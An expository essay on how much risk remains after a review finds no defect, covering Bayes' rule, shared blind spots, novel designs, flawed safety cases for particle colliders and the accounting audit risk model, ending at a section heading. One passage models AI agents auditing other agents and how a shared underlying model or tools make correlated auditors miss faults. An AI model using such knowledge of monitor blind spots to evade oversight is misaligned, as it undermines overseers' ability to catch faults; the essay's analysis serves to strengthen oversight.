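# Residual Risk After a Clean Review

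## Defects, reviews and Bayes' rule

Engineers, auditors and regulators review things before other people depend on them. An inspector checks the drawings of a bridge, a laboratory tests a new drug for toxic effects, and programmers read the code that will control an aircraft. Many of these reviews find no defects, and the bridge, drug or code goes into use. The people who rely on it then have to judge how worried they should still be after a competent review has found nothing.

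The probability that a defect remains after a clean review depends on how likely a defect was before the review and how often that kind of review misses one. Bayes' rule, a theorem about how to update a probability given new evidence, combines the two. The calculation is short, but finding trustworthy numbers for it takes much longer.

### Definitions

A *defect* is a property of a design or product that can cause the harm the review is meant to rule out, so what counts as a defect depends on that harm. A misspelt heading in an aircraft maintenance manual is a defect in a proofreading review but not in a review of whether the aircraft can crash. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) similarly counts only those faults in safety-critical software that could lead to failures of the severity under consideration.

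A review gives a *clean result* when it reports no defect. The *prior*, p, is the probability before the review that a defect is present. The *miss probability*, m, is the probability of a clean result when a defect is present. *Coverage*, 1 − m, is the probability that the review catches a defect that is present. A *false alarm* is a defect reported in a sound design, and f is the probability of a false alarm when the design is sound. The *remaining probability*, r, is the probability that a defect is present, given a clean result.

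The miss probability m is the chance that a defective design passes review, while the remaining probability r is the chance that a design that has passed is defective. They are easy to confuse because both involve a defect and a clean result, but their values can differ greatly.

### Counting designs

Suppose that 10,000 designs go to review and 100 of them are defective, so that p is 1%. The review misses 80% of defects but never raises a false alarm. Reviewers therefore pass 80 defective designs and all 9,900 sound ones. Of these 9,980 clean results, 80 are for defective designs, so a clean result lowers the probability of a defect from 1% to 0.80%. Although the review misses most defects, the remaining probability is under 1%, almost entirely because the prior was already low.

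The general formula follows from the same count. Out of N designs, pN are defective, and pmN of those pass. The other (1 − p)N are sound, and (1 − p)(1 − f)N of those pass. Dividing the defective passes by all the passes, N cancels:

r = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

False alarms change only the number of sound designs that pass. If the same reviewers also flagged 10% of the sound designs, 8,910 of these would pass instead of 9,900, and r would be 80 out of 8,990, or 0.89%. If they flagged 20%, r would be 80 out of 8,000, which is 1.00% again. They would then flag one design in five whether or not it had a defect, so a clean result from them would carry no information.

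In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (2005), the psychologists Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir apply the same rule to a drug that has shown no toxic effect in a test. They calculate the probability that the drug is harmless (1 − r) from the test's sensitivity (coverage), its selectivity (1 − f) and the prior. They also point out that sensitivity and selectivity trade off. A reviewer who reports defects on slighter suspicion will catch more real ones but also wrongly flag more sound designs, so a claim of high coverage means little without the false-alarm rate.

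The denominator is the share of all designs that pass, so r equals p times m divided by that share. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on checking the reasoning of large language models, proves this identity for a finite batch of answers, some of which are reviewed while the rest go out unreviewed. The same gain in coverage lowers the remaining probability more where defects are common, so comparing two reviews by their remaining probabilities is fair only if both worked on the same population. Otherwise, a reviewer may have very few bad passes just because the batch had few defects.

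### The odds form

Odds are the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. Among clean results there are pm defective designs for every (1 − p)(1 − f) sound ones, which gives

r / (1 − r) = p / (1 − p) × m / (1 − f)

In the example, the review changes the odds of a defect from 1 to 99 to 0.8 to 99. The last factor, m / (1 − f), is called the likelihood ratio and is the review's entire effect on the odds. A clean result provides no evidence if the ratio is 1 and only weak evidence if it is 0.8. Reviewers who missed only one defect in ten and raised no false alarms would lower the ratio to 0.1 and the remaining probability of a defect in the example to 0.10%.

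The odds form also extends to repeated reviews, whose factors multiply if their misses are independent. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which deals with the automated checking of computer code, gives an example with twenty readings. If each reading has one chance in a thousand of catching a given defect, all twenty miss it 98% of the time. If each has one chance in twenty, all twenty still miss it 36% of the time, so a defect missed in every reading may still be one that a reading could catch. Starting from a prior of 1%, and with no false alarms, twenty clean readings would leave a 0.98% chance that the defect is present in the first case and a 0.36% chance in the second.

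Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose the reviewers' method always finds 20 of the 100 defects in the example and never finds the other 80. Those 80 are a *shared blind spot*, a class of defects that every reviewer using the same method misses. The first review still leaves 80 defects among 9,980 clean results, so a single round of reviews can't show whether the misses are independent. A second review by the same method would change nothing, whereas with independent misses it would catch another 16 defects and leave 64 among 9,964 designs, or 0.64%.

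### Absence of evidence

By the odds form, a clean result lowers the probability that a design is defective exactly when m is smaller than 1 − f, that is, when defective designs pass less often than sound ones (assuming a prior strictly between 0 and 1). The motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore wrong if taken literally, since it would make every clean result worthless. *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens 2008), a comment on a paper by Elliott Sober, calls the underlying equivalence the "risk principle": an experiment that can confirm a hypothesis must also be able to disconfirm it. For reviews, this means that if a reported defect would raise the probability that a design is defective, a clean result must lower it.

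The two possible changes in probability must also balance. The prior equals the average of the probabilities the reviewer might end up with, each weighted by how likely it is. The forum LessWrong calls this law *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. In the example, a design has a 0.2% chance of a report, which would raise the probability of a defect to 100%, and a 99.8% chance of a clean result, which would lower it to 0.80%. The weighted average is 1.00%, the prior. An expected clean result can therefore change the probability only a little, while a rare finding changes it a great deal. Certification of critical software is similarly lopsided. Rushby and colleagues say that nobody expects assessors to find faults at that late stage, and that finding any would cast serious doubt on the whole development process.

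A clean review is evidence against a defect only if someone looked for one. In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, the philosopher Stephens (2011) gives conditions under which failing to find something counts against its existence. The searcher must not already be certain of the hypothesis. The sign looked for must be more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, which rules out cases where nobody looked. The searcher must also take account of everything else known. For example, a lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has come by, but not if a friend staying there likes to cover up bear tracks, because then there would be no tracks in either case. A supplier who knows what signs the reviewers look for, and removes them without fixing the defect, has the same effect on m.

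*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) uses a formal model of a firm and its inspector to distinguish a search that finds nothing from no search. An audit that finds nothing raises the probability that the firm is of the compliant kind. A period with no audit leaves that probability unchanged, because in the model the firm's conduct doesn't affect its chance of being passed over. The two can look the same to an outsider, since neither produces bad news, so anyone told that "no problems have been reported" should ask whether a review took place.

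People have also argued the opposite, that silence is a bad sign. In February 1942 Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese-Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that a coordinated attack was coming. The LessWrong essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007) argues that this was a mistake. A secret network might well hold back, but people with no network are even more likely to commit no sabotage, so the quiet was evidence against Warren's conclusion. Some readers objected that he had more than two possibilities to weigh, and that quiet could favour a disciplined organisation over scattered individual malcontents.

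That objection is partly right, and it also applies to reviews. With the blind spot described above, a clean result rules out the 20 defects that the method always catches. The probability of a defect in the blind spot then rises from 0.8000% to 0.8016%, while the probability of any defect falls from 1.00% to 0.80%. The rise is far too small to make a clean result grounds for alarm.

### How strong the evidence is

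Stephens says that his argument gives the direction of the change but not its size. Philosophers' disagreement about what the motto means is about the size. According to Strevens, Sober reads the motto as a loose way of saying that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence. Sober's main example is a dig for fossils of a form intermediate between two species. Fossils form rarely and diggers find few of them, so a dig would quite likely turn up nothing even if the creature had existed.

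Strevens offers another reading, in which the problem is that nobody can say how weak the evidence is. If the intermediate form never existed, the dig will fail to find it. If it did exist, the chance of failure depends on where it lived, how it died, whether its remains fossilised and whether the expedition dug in the right place, and scientists can reasonably disagree about each of these. They will agree that an empty dig is evidence that the creature never existed, but they have no agreed way to choose between "it probably never existed" and "we have not looked nearly hard enough". Strevens thinks it is worth nothing to science to agree that evidence counts against a hypothesis without agreeing on how much.

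For reviews this is the more serious of the two worries, because the miss probability, m, is the sort of number he has in mind. It depends on what kinds of defect are present and where they are, and a reviewer who has found nothing has learned little about either. But experimenters can at least partly measure m by putting known defects into a design and counting how many the reviewers catch, a test that is not possible with fossil digs. This does not fully answer the objection, because real defects may be harder to find than planted ones.

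In simple cases, it is easy to see what makes silence strong or weak evidence. *Missing data as data* compares two surveys of a city, one reaching 99% of the population and the other 10%, in which nobody reports a burglary. The zero from the wider survey is plainly better evidence that burglary is rare. Hahn and colleagues give the example of an organiser who says that a colleague "hasn't said that he's not coming" to a staff picnic. We can be confident that he is coming if everyone, including him, has replied, but the remark gives no evidence if nobody has replied yet.

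The same psychologists tested whether people weigh such evidence sensibly. They gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues in which one speaker tries to persuade another, and asked how convinced the listener should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Arguments for a negative conclusion scored slightly lower than arguments for a positive one, 4.27 against 4.53. The reliability of the source made a much larger difference, with scores of 5.58 for good sources and 3.21 for poor ones. The dialogues covered topics such as cloning and the privatisation of public transport, so the results do not show that professionals read clean reviews correctly. They do fit the view in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) that the textbook examples of arguing from ignorance are weak rather than invalid.

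### From probability to risk

The remaining probability, r, measures only how likely it is that a defect is present. Some defects cause a failure the first time anyone uses the product, while others do so only after a coincidence that may never happen. *Remaining risk* combines r with how often the defect would cause failure and how much harm each failure would do.

Let θ, the *failure rate*, be the probability that a defective product fails on one use. A product that has passed review then fails on a given use with probability rθ, because a sound product, by definition, does not fail in the way at issue. Rushby and colleagues extend this to many uses. If the uses are independent, the probability of getting through n of them without a failure is

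(1 − r) + r(1 − θ)^n

The first term does not shrink as n grows. With r at 0.80%, the chance of never seeing a failure stays above 99.2% however long the product remains in service. Within that limit, the chance of a failure depends on the failure rate. If a defect causes a failure once in a hundred uses, it is almost certain to cause one within 1,000 uses, so the overall chance of a failure is about 0.80%. If the rate is once in a million uses, the overall chance over the same 1,000 uses is about eight in a million. Expected harm is the expected number of failures times the harm in each, so two products with the same r can differ enormously in it.

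Assessors seldom know any of these quantities exactly. Since r rises with p, m and f, a cautious assessor can put the top of each plausible range into the formula. A prior of at most 2% and a miss probability of at most 90%, with no false alarms, give a remaining probability of at most 1.8%. Failure rates need more elaborate methods. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, let an assessor state only how likely the failure probability is to fall within certain ranges, and then calculate with the least favourable prior that fits those statements. They warn that the least favourable prior for one claim about the software need not be the least favourable for another.

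Each quantity has its own sources of evidence. Evidence for the prior comes from the record of earlier, similar designs and from knowledge of how much the specification and the physics leave open. Experiments with planted defects inform the miss probability, and they also yield a false-alarm rate if the reviewers see designs known to be sound. Runs of tests without failure are evidence about the failure rate and, through it, about whether there is a defect at all. Formal models show how to combine these numbers but don't supply them. Reports of defects that slipped through a clean review can show what a method overlooks and how much harm followed, but estimating a rate also requires a count of the clean results that held up.

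## How the prior and the miss probability combine in familiar and new designs

Consider two designs. One is a small variation on something engineers have built hundreds of times, and the other is unlike anything they have built before. Suppose that the familiar design has a 1% chance of containing a defect and the new one a 30% chance. Suppose also that a poor review misses 80% of defects, a good review misses 5%, and neither ever raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the remaining probability of a defect is:

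| | Poor review (m = 80%) | Good review (m = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar design (p = 1%) | 0.80% | 0.05% |
| New design (p = 30%) | 25.5% | 2.1% |

If a defect would do the same harm in either design, the poor review of the familiar design leaves less risk than the good review of the new one. The familiar design would be safer even without a review, since its 1% chance of a defect is lower than the 2.1% chance that remains in the new design after review. To match the familiar design's 0.80% after review, the new design's reviewers could miss only 1.9% of defects. The new design's odds of a defect start out about 42 times higher (3 to 7, against 1 to 99), so its reviewers have to miss defects about 42 times less often than the familiar design's reviewers do.

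A review can therefore have low coverage and still leave little remaining risk. If the reviewers would have missed most defects, m is high, but the product may still be very unlikely to have one. Showing that the reviewers catch 95% of defects is also not enough to show that a new product is safe.

### Where the reassurance comes from

With no false alarms, dividing the formula for r by p gives the share of the original probability that survives a clean result:

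r / p = m / (1 − p(1 − m))

When p is small, the denominator is close to 1, so r is close to pm and a clean result reduces the risk by a fraction of about 1 − m. For the familiar design, the poor review reduces the risk by 19.8% and the good review by 95.0%. For the new design, the reductions are slightly smaller, at 14.9% and 93.0%. Because a clean review only scales the risk down, the remaining risk depends heavily on the initial risk.

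Anyone who relies on a clean result from the poor review of the familiar design is relying almost entirely on the assessors' prior of 1%. For most products, assessors base that prior on the record of past designs. If the true prior were 10%, the same clean result would leave a remaining probability of 8.2%.

Whether 0.80% is low enough depends on the harm. A maker of kitchen timers might accept defects in eight of every thousand approved designs, but an airline could not. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) recalls that in the 1980s his colleague Bev Littlewood began to question the sales talk about Airbus's fly-by-wire controls, in which computers carry out the pilot's commands. The claimed probability of catastrophic failure was 10⁻⁹ per flight. A 0.80% chance of a defect that would cause one crash per million flights is enough to bring the average probability of a crash to 8 × 10⁻⁹ per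 flight, eight times the claimed figure.

The acceptable error probability is even lower for an experiment that could conceivably destroy the Earth. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, a paper on the safety of a particle collider in the United States, calls an error probability of 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ or even 10⁻⁶ "alarmingly high" when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe.

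### Why novelty can raise both quantities

For a familiar design, an assessor can set p by looking up how earlier, similar designs turned out. A new design has no such reference class, or only a loose one, such as "first attempts by experienced teams", whose fit the assessor has to guess.

Known constraints rule out most failures in familiar designs. An engineer who knows the span, load and material of an ordinary steel beam can calculate whether it will bend too far, and has a short list of other things to check. In a weakly constrained design, the specification or the physics leaves much of the behaviour undetermined, so the design can fail in more ways and reviewers have fewer grounds for ruling any of them out.

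The philosopher Toby Ord made this argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that CERN switched on in 2008. Some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole or another object that would destroy the Earth, and CERN's defenders answered with calculations that put the chance very low. In a Practical Ethics post, *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, Ord replied that physicists already know that their theories fail to merge relativity with quantum mechanics, so they don't fully understand tiny objects that are extremely dense or moving near the speed of light, which are what the collider produces. He added that physicists of the late nineteenth century had much better grounds for confidence in Newtonian mechanics, and would still have been wrong to say that no experiment could curve space and time.

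Novelty can also make defects easier to miss. Reviewers' checklists, test suites and calculations grew out of earlier failures and may not cover a new kind of defect. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954. The bomb's designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Checking their arithmetic would not have exposed the omission.

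An assessor's hopes and expectations can raise m further. Ord and colleagues point out that risk assessors often have several models to choose from and know that all of them are incomplete. An assessor who wants a particular answer can then drift towards the assumptions that produce it. Assessors have less freedom to do this when the system is well understood.

### When nobody knows how new the design is

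Reviewers often can't tell whether a design is new in a way that matters. A small change to a familiar product may completely alter its behaviour. Suppose the assessors think a design is 80% likely to be ordinary, with p = 1% and m = 20%, and 20% likely to be novel, with p = 30% and m = 90%.

Out of 10,000 such designs, 8,000 are ordinary. Of these, 80 are defective, and 16 of those pass review. The other 2,000 designs are novel. Of these, 600 are defective, and 540 of those pass. Reviewers therefore pass 556 defective designs and 9,320 sound ones, so r is 556 out of 9,876, or 5.6%. Novel designs account for 540 of the 556 defective designs that pass, so 97% of r comes from the possibility that the design is novel.

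Someone who assumes a miss probability of 20% throughout will expect only 120 defective novel designs to pass, and will calculate r as 1.4%. Using averages over all 10,000 designs also gives the wrong answer. The average prior is 6.8% and the average miss probability is 34%, which together give an r of 2.4%, less than half the correct value. The miss probability has to be averaged over the defective designs alone, where it is 82% because most of the defects are in the designs that reviewers understand least.

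Review already works well for ordinary designs, so catching every defect in them would lower r only from 5.6% to 5.5%. Cutting reviewers' miss probability for novel designs from 90% to 50% would lower it to 3.3%. Finding out which kind of design they have would be more informative still, since a clean result leaves a 0.2% chance of a defect in an ordinary design and a 27.8% chance in a novel one. The clean result itself hardly helps them find out, because it lowers the probability that the design is novel only from 20% to 19.6%.

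### Repeated reviews with a shared blind spot

If one review leaves too much risk, the obvious response is to commission more, but a shared blind spot limits how much they help. Let b be the share of defects in the blind spot, and q the probability that one reviewer misses a defect outside it. If misses outside the blind spot are independent, the probability that n reviews all miss a defect is

m = b + (1 − b)q^n

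The second term shrinks towards zero as the reviews accumulate, but b stays where it is. With b = 0.3 and q = 0.5, a single review misses 65% of defects. Someone who knew only that figure, and assumed that all misses were independent, would calculate m after n reviews as 0.65^n. For the new design, with p = 30%, the two calculations give these remaining probabilities:

| Clean reviews | With the shared blind spot | If wrongly treated as independent |
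|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| 2 | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| 5 | 12.1% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 11.4% | 0.57% |

The two columns are close after two reviews, so the mistake of assuming independence would be easy to overlook. After ten reviews, that assumption understates the remaining probability by a factor of twenty. Further reviews by the same method can't bring that probability below 11.4%.

Changing the review method lowers r more than repeating the same method. After five clean reviews, a sixth by the same method would lower r from 12.1% to 11.8%. If the sixth review instead used an unrelated method that also missed 65% of defects, but independently of the earlier reviews, a clean result would lower r to 8.2%.

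Software engineers have known for decades that work done separately can still fail together. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Theorists have explained that this can happen even when programs share no code, because some inputs are hard for everyone and different programs go wrong on them.

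Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, from September 2026, concerns AI agents, systems that plan and use software tools with little supervision. Companies have begun to use AI agents to audit other agents, and the two may share a substrate, the paper's term for the underlying language model, the tools, the safety filters and the computers they run on. With probability γ, something in the shared components makes every auditor miss a fault. Otherwise, each auditor misses it independently with probability q. The probability that a fault escapes k auditors is then γ + (1 − γ)q^k, which is the blind-spot formula with γ in place of b.

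The effect is large even with one auditor. If the audited agent and the auditing agent each miss 10% of faults, and 90% of those misses have a common cause, the auditor catches only 9.9% of the faults left for it to find, which are those the audited agent missed. An independent auditor would catch 90% of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander also assume that a company's internal audit team reports a fault it has found with probability 0.6, so the team finds and reports only 5.9% of such faults. That figure applies to two of their four kinds of fault. The team finds none of the other two kinds, such as an operator altering the log afterwards, because the records available to it would show no trace of them.

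Ghanem and Al-Bander chose these values rather than measuring them, and they warn against quoting the results as detection rates for any real system. When they vary the common share of misses from 80% to 95% and the reporting probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the 5.9% result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out faults that the human auditors would find themselves.

One measured value of the correlation between reviewers comes from a study in which nine language models from seven families judged pieces of text. Their errors were so strongly correlated that their nine votes were worth only about two independent ones. If reviewers who each missed 10% of faults were correlated to the same degree, the blind-spot model would allow up to 4.6% of all faults to lie in a blind spot, where every reviewer is certain to miss them. Two independent reviewers would together miss only 1%. But judging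 text may differ from auditing, and 4.6% is only the largest blind spot that the correlation allows. If faults vary in difficulty and none is certain to be missed by everyone, the same correlation between pairs of reviewers is still possible. Nine reviewers would then together miss 0.94% of faults, against 4.64% with the largest blind spot.

An experimenter therefore can't establish b by comparing pairs of reviewers, however many pairs there are. Establishing b requires panels of at least three reviewers and faults the experimenter already knows about, such as planted defects.

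### When the safety argument may be wrong

Calculations of risk can have blind spots too. Suppose that a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues argue that this is only the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe, A for the argument being sound and ¬A for its being unsound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

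where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. The report supplies only P(X|A). In their example the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe is unlikely, and they put that chance at one in a thousand as well. The overall probability comes to just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

As with the mixture of ordinary and novel designs, nearly all the probability lies in the case that the assessment did not cover, and a smaller calculated probability would not change that. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. If the report in the example had given 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of 10⁻⁹, the overall probability would still be one in a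 million.

Ord and colleagues base their estimate of the chance of a flaw on retractions. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Since papers with serious mistakes aren't always retracted, they treat this as a lower limit. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of attempts to stop the LHC, suggests using the same rate as a minimum for the chance that CERN's main paper on black holes was wrong. For calculation errors, Ord and colleagues cite hospitals, where staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, and suggest one error per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable rate for risk assessors.

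These comparisons are loose, because many mistakes in published papers leave the conclusion intact and physicists checked the collider arguments more closely than reviewers check most articles. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that the chance of a flaw in any long argument is as low as one in a billion.

They also split the soundness of an argument into three parts: an adequate theory (T), an adequate model built on that theory (M) and correct calculations (C). If calculation errors are independent of the other two, then

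P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Repeating a calculation tests only the last factor. It might have caught the error that lost NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old would still have been wrong, because his theory didn't account for radioactivity, which generates heat inside the Earth and was unknown to him.

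A flaw of this kind turned up in the safety case for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State. The worry was about strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more strangelets until they had consumed the planet. An influential analysis used about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw overall.

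In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural bombardment by cosmic rays, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and arrived at a risk below 10⁻¹² per year. Experts had missed a real flaw in an important argument, but the corrected limit was lower than the original. A flawed argument may still have a true conclusion, which matters a good deal for the value of P(X|¬A).

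Giddings and Mangano built a layered safety case for the LHC. They argued that any black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep its electric charge, and stable charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If that argument failed too, cosmic rays would also be making dangerous black holes in dense stars, and those stars would not survive to the ages astronomers observe. Ord and colleagues praise this approach because each argument covers some of the ways the others might fail, much as a review by a different method does. But the layers can be weaker than they look. According to *The Black Hole Case*, if one supporting source failed, the argument would rest on three observed stars, and the astronomers who reported on them did not know anyone would use their data this way.

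Ord and colleagues then ask how low the unknown probabilities would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people alive at the time. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, the probability that the safety case is flawed, P(¬A), times the probability of disaster if it is, P(X|¬A), must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. They assume for the sake of argument that only one in 10,000 safety cases of similar quality has a serious error. P(X|¬A) must then be below 0.15%. They think assuming so low a figure without a further argument would be "overly bold", and conclude that CERN's report should not settle the question.

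They stress that these numbers are illustrations. Ord's own overall estimate of the chance of disaster was between one in 10,000 and one in a million, according to a correction at the end of Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. By the same calculation, that is between 650,000 and 6,500 expected deaths.

### Probabilities without evidence

When Ord presented the argument at a conference in Oxford in 2008, Mangano objected furiously. "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything," he said, as Reason reported. Ord answered that the estimate should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's survival. When Reason's correspondent, Ronald Bailey, asked for another example, Ord could not think of one.

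*Probing the Improbable* distinguishes dropping a pencil from running a particle collider. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but nobody has a plausible mechanism by which it would. Not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two possibilities cancel out. Physicists had described mechanisms by which a collider might destroy the world, though they thought these extremely unlikely to operate.

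The paper also considers the objection that doubt about an argument could lower the probability of disaster as easily as raise it. That is true in general, since the overall probability rises only if P(X|¬A) exceeds P(X|A). But when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other figure will be higher.

A more serious complaint is that nobody has evidence for the numbers. Thorstad (2025) makes this complaint in *Epistemics (Part 10)* against longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do. He says that when critics call a longtermist claim implausible, some longtermists reply that it surely deserves a probability of 1%, and that 1% is enough when the stakes are so high. Thorstad answers that anyone can invent hypotheses with enormous stakes, and that most of these must have tiny probabilities because they contradict one another.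 For example, he would happily assign a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. A strong and specific claim therefore has a tiny probability by default, and anyone who wants a larger one has to argue for it.

Thorstad's point also applies to P(X|¬A), though he isn't writing about colliders. The physicists' argument could be flawed in many ways, perhaps very few of which would lead to the destruction of the Earth. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, setting P(X|¬A) at one in a thousand gives 650 expected deaths, while setting it at one in a million gives 0.65. The result therefore depends on a probability that Ord and colleagues admit they have very little idea how to set. The forum post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* makes the general point that uncertainty is not evidence. If an invented probability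 is wrong by a factor of a thousand, anything calculated from it may be wrong by the same factor.

Safety engineers have had a similar debate over putting numbers on confidence. A NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found little evidence that any of the proposed methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Their proponents usually offered an example that gave a plausible answer, rather than an experiment or a historical study. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use probability as only one of four ways to assess a safety argument. They also examine its logic, subject it to determined criticism and consider the remaining risks.

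One reply is that these probabilities are unavoidable, because anyone who takes a safety report at face value has already assumed some. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the true risk can be close to one in a billion only if P(X|¬A) is around one in a million or less. That figure needs evidence as much as a higher one does. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad criticises, argues in the comments on Thorstad's post that people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so neither side can treat its own prior as the default and leave the other to do all the arguing. He adds that when the stakes are very high, even an unlikely hypothesis may be likely enough to matter.

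Decision-makers often can't wait for better numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, notes that the shuttle's engineers had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers commonly use imprecise and disputed probabilities based on expert judgement, and when doing nothing is itself one of the options, they can't avoid choosing. This justifies using rough numbers, but it doesn't help them decide between one in a thousand and one in a million.

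To justify a low P(X|¬A), assessors need evidence that still holds if the main argument fails. Bailey thought that the collider had such evidence, since similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years without visible disaster, and they happen whichever theory is correct. The comparison has weaknesses besides the one that Tegmark and Bostrom found. For instance, debris from a cosmic ray hitting a planet flies off at great speed, while debris from a head-on collision in an accelerator can be slow enough to linger. Even so, much of this evidence would probably still hold if there were a mistake somewhere in the safety case. That is a good reason to put P(X|¬A) well below 0.15%, and so to think that Ord and colleagues were too pessimistic about the LHC in particular. Their general argument still holds, because answering it required evidence from outside the calculation.

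When a commenter on his Practical Ethics post asked what a proper assessment would involve, Ord called for honesty about how much the safety case depended on speculative physics, and for scientists to challenge it, but he did not ask CERN for a precise figure. *Probing the Improbable* similarly recommends that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that one team try to assess the risk objectively while a second tries to demonstrate a danger.

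The history of earlier claims can replace some of the guesswork. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, accept that nobody can be certain of a claim about software safety and that expert judgement will still play a part. Strigini (2023), in workshop slides, proposes studying the past to learn how much to doubt each kind of claim about each kind of system. This is easier for ordinary products than for machines that might destroy the planet, because ordinary products have failed often enough to leave a record.

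Where there is no record, assessors can still work backwards from the risk they are willing to accept, as Ord and colleagues did. In the mixture of ordinary and novel designs, a remaining probability below 1% would require assessors to be at least 97% sure that the design is ordinary. Engineers who know the design can debate whether they are that sure and, if not, what they would need to learn to become that sure.

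## Audit risk in company accounts and elections

Accountants have been multiplying priors by miss probabilities for decades. A company's auditors check its accounts and give an opinion on whether they contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to mislead people who rely on them. Many auditors plan this work with a formula known as the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

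*Inherent risk* is the probability that a material error would arise if the company had no controls. *Control risk* is the probability that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct such an error. Multiplying the two gives the prior, p, which is the probability that an error is present when the auditors start work. *Detection risk* is the miss probability, m, which is the probability that the auditors miss an error that is present.

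Audit risk is pm, the probability that the accounts contain a material error and the auditors miss it. Someone reading a clean opinion needs to know r, the probability that the accounts still contain a material error, which is pm divided by the share of audits that come out clean.

### How far apart the two numbers can be

Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, gave an example with three checks. The company's internal controls miss 30% of material errors. The auditors' analytical review, which looks for implausible figures, misses 40% of the errors that get past the controls, and their detailed tests of individual items miss 25% of those still undetected. Together the checks miss 3% of material errors (0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25). Leslie assumed that the checks never raise a false alarm.

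| Prior probability of a material error | Error present and missed (joint) | Error present, given a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15% | 0.16% |
| 25% | 0.75% | 0.99% |
| 50% | 1.50% | 2.91% |
| 75% | 2.25% | 8.26% |
| 95% | 2.85% | 36.31% |

With a prior of 95%, 9,500 of 10,000 sets of accounts contain a material error. The checks miss 285 of them, so the joint figure is 2.85% of all the accounts. The checks find errors in the other 9,215, so only 785 sets come through clean, and 285 of those are wrong. The joint figure can never exceed 3% in this example, even if the auditors are certain that there is an error and a clean audit therefore shows only that they missed it.

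Leslie criticised the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Its earlier formula left out inherent risk, in effect setting it at 100%, and so gave a risk of 3% for every client in the example. That figure is too low whenever the prior probability of an error exceeds about 51%, even though the assumption behind it looks cautious. A newer standard let auditors multiply by inherent risk as well, which Leslie thought could make matters worse. With a prior of 25%, the first two checks alone bring the product down to 3%, so auditors aiming for 3% could skip the detailed tests, but the probability of an error after a clean audit would then be 3.8%. With a prior of 75%, the newer formula allows a sample 21% smaller than the earlier formula required, whereas reducing the probability of an error after a clean audit to 3% would require one 77% larger.

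One could reply that most clients have priors below 50%, so auditors using the earlier formula do too much work more often than too little. Leslie answered that excessive work on other companies does not compensate investors who lose money on one badly audited company.

### The planning defence and Kinney's reply

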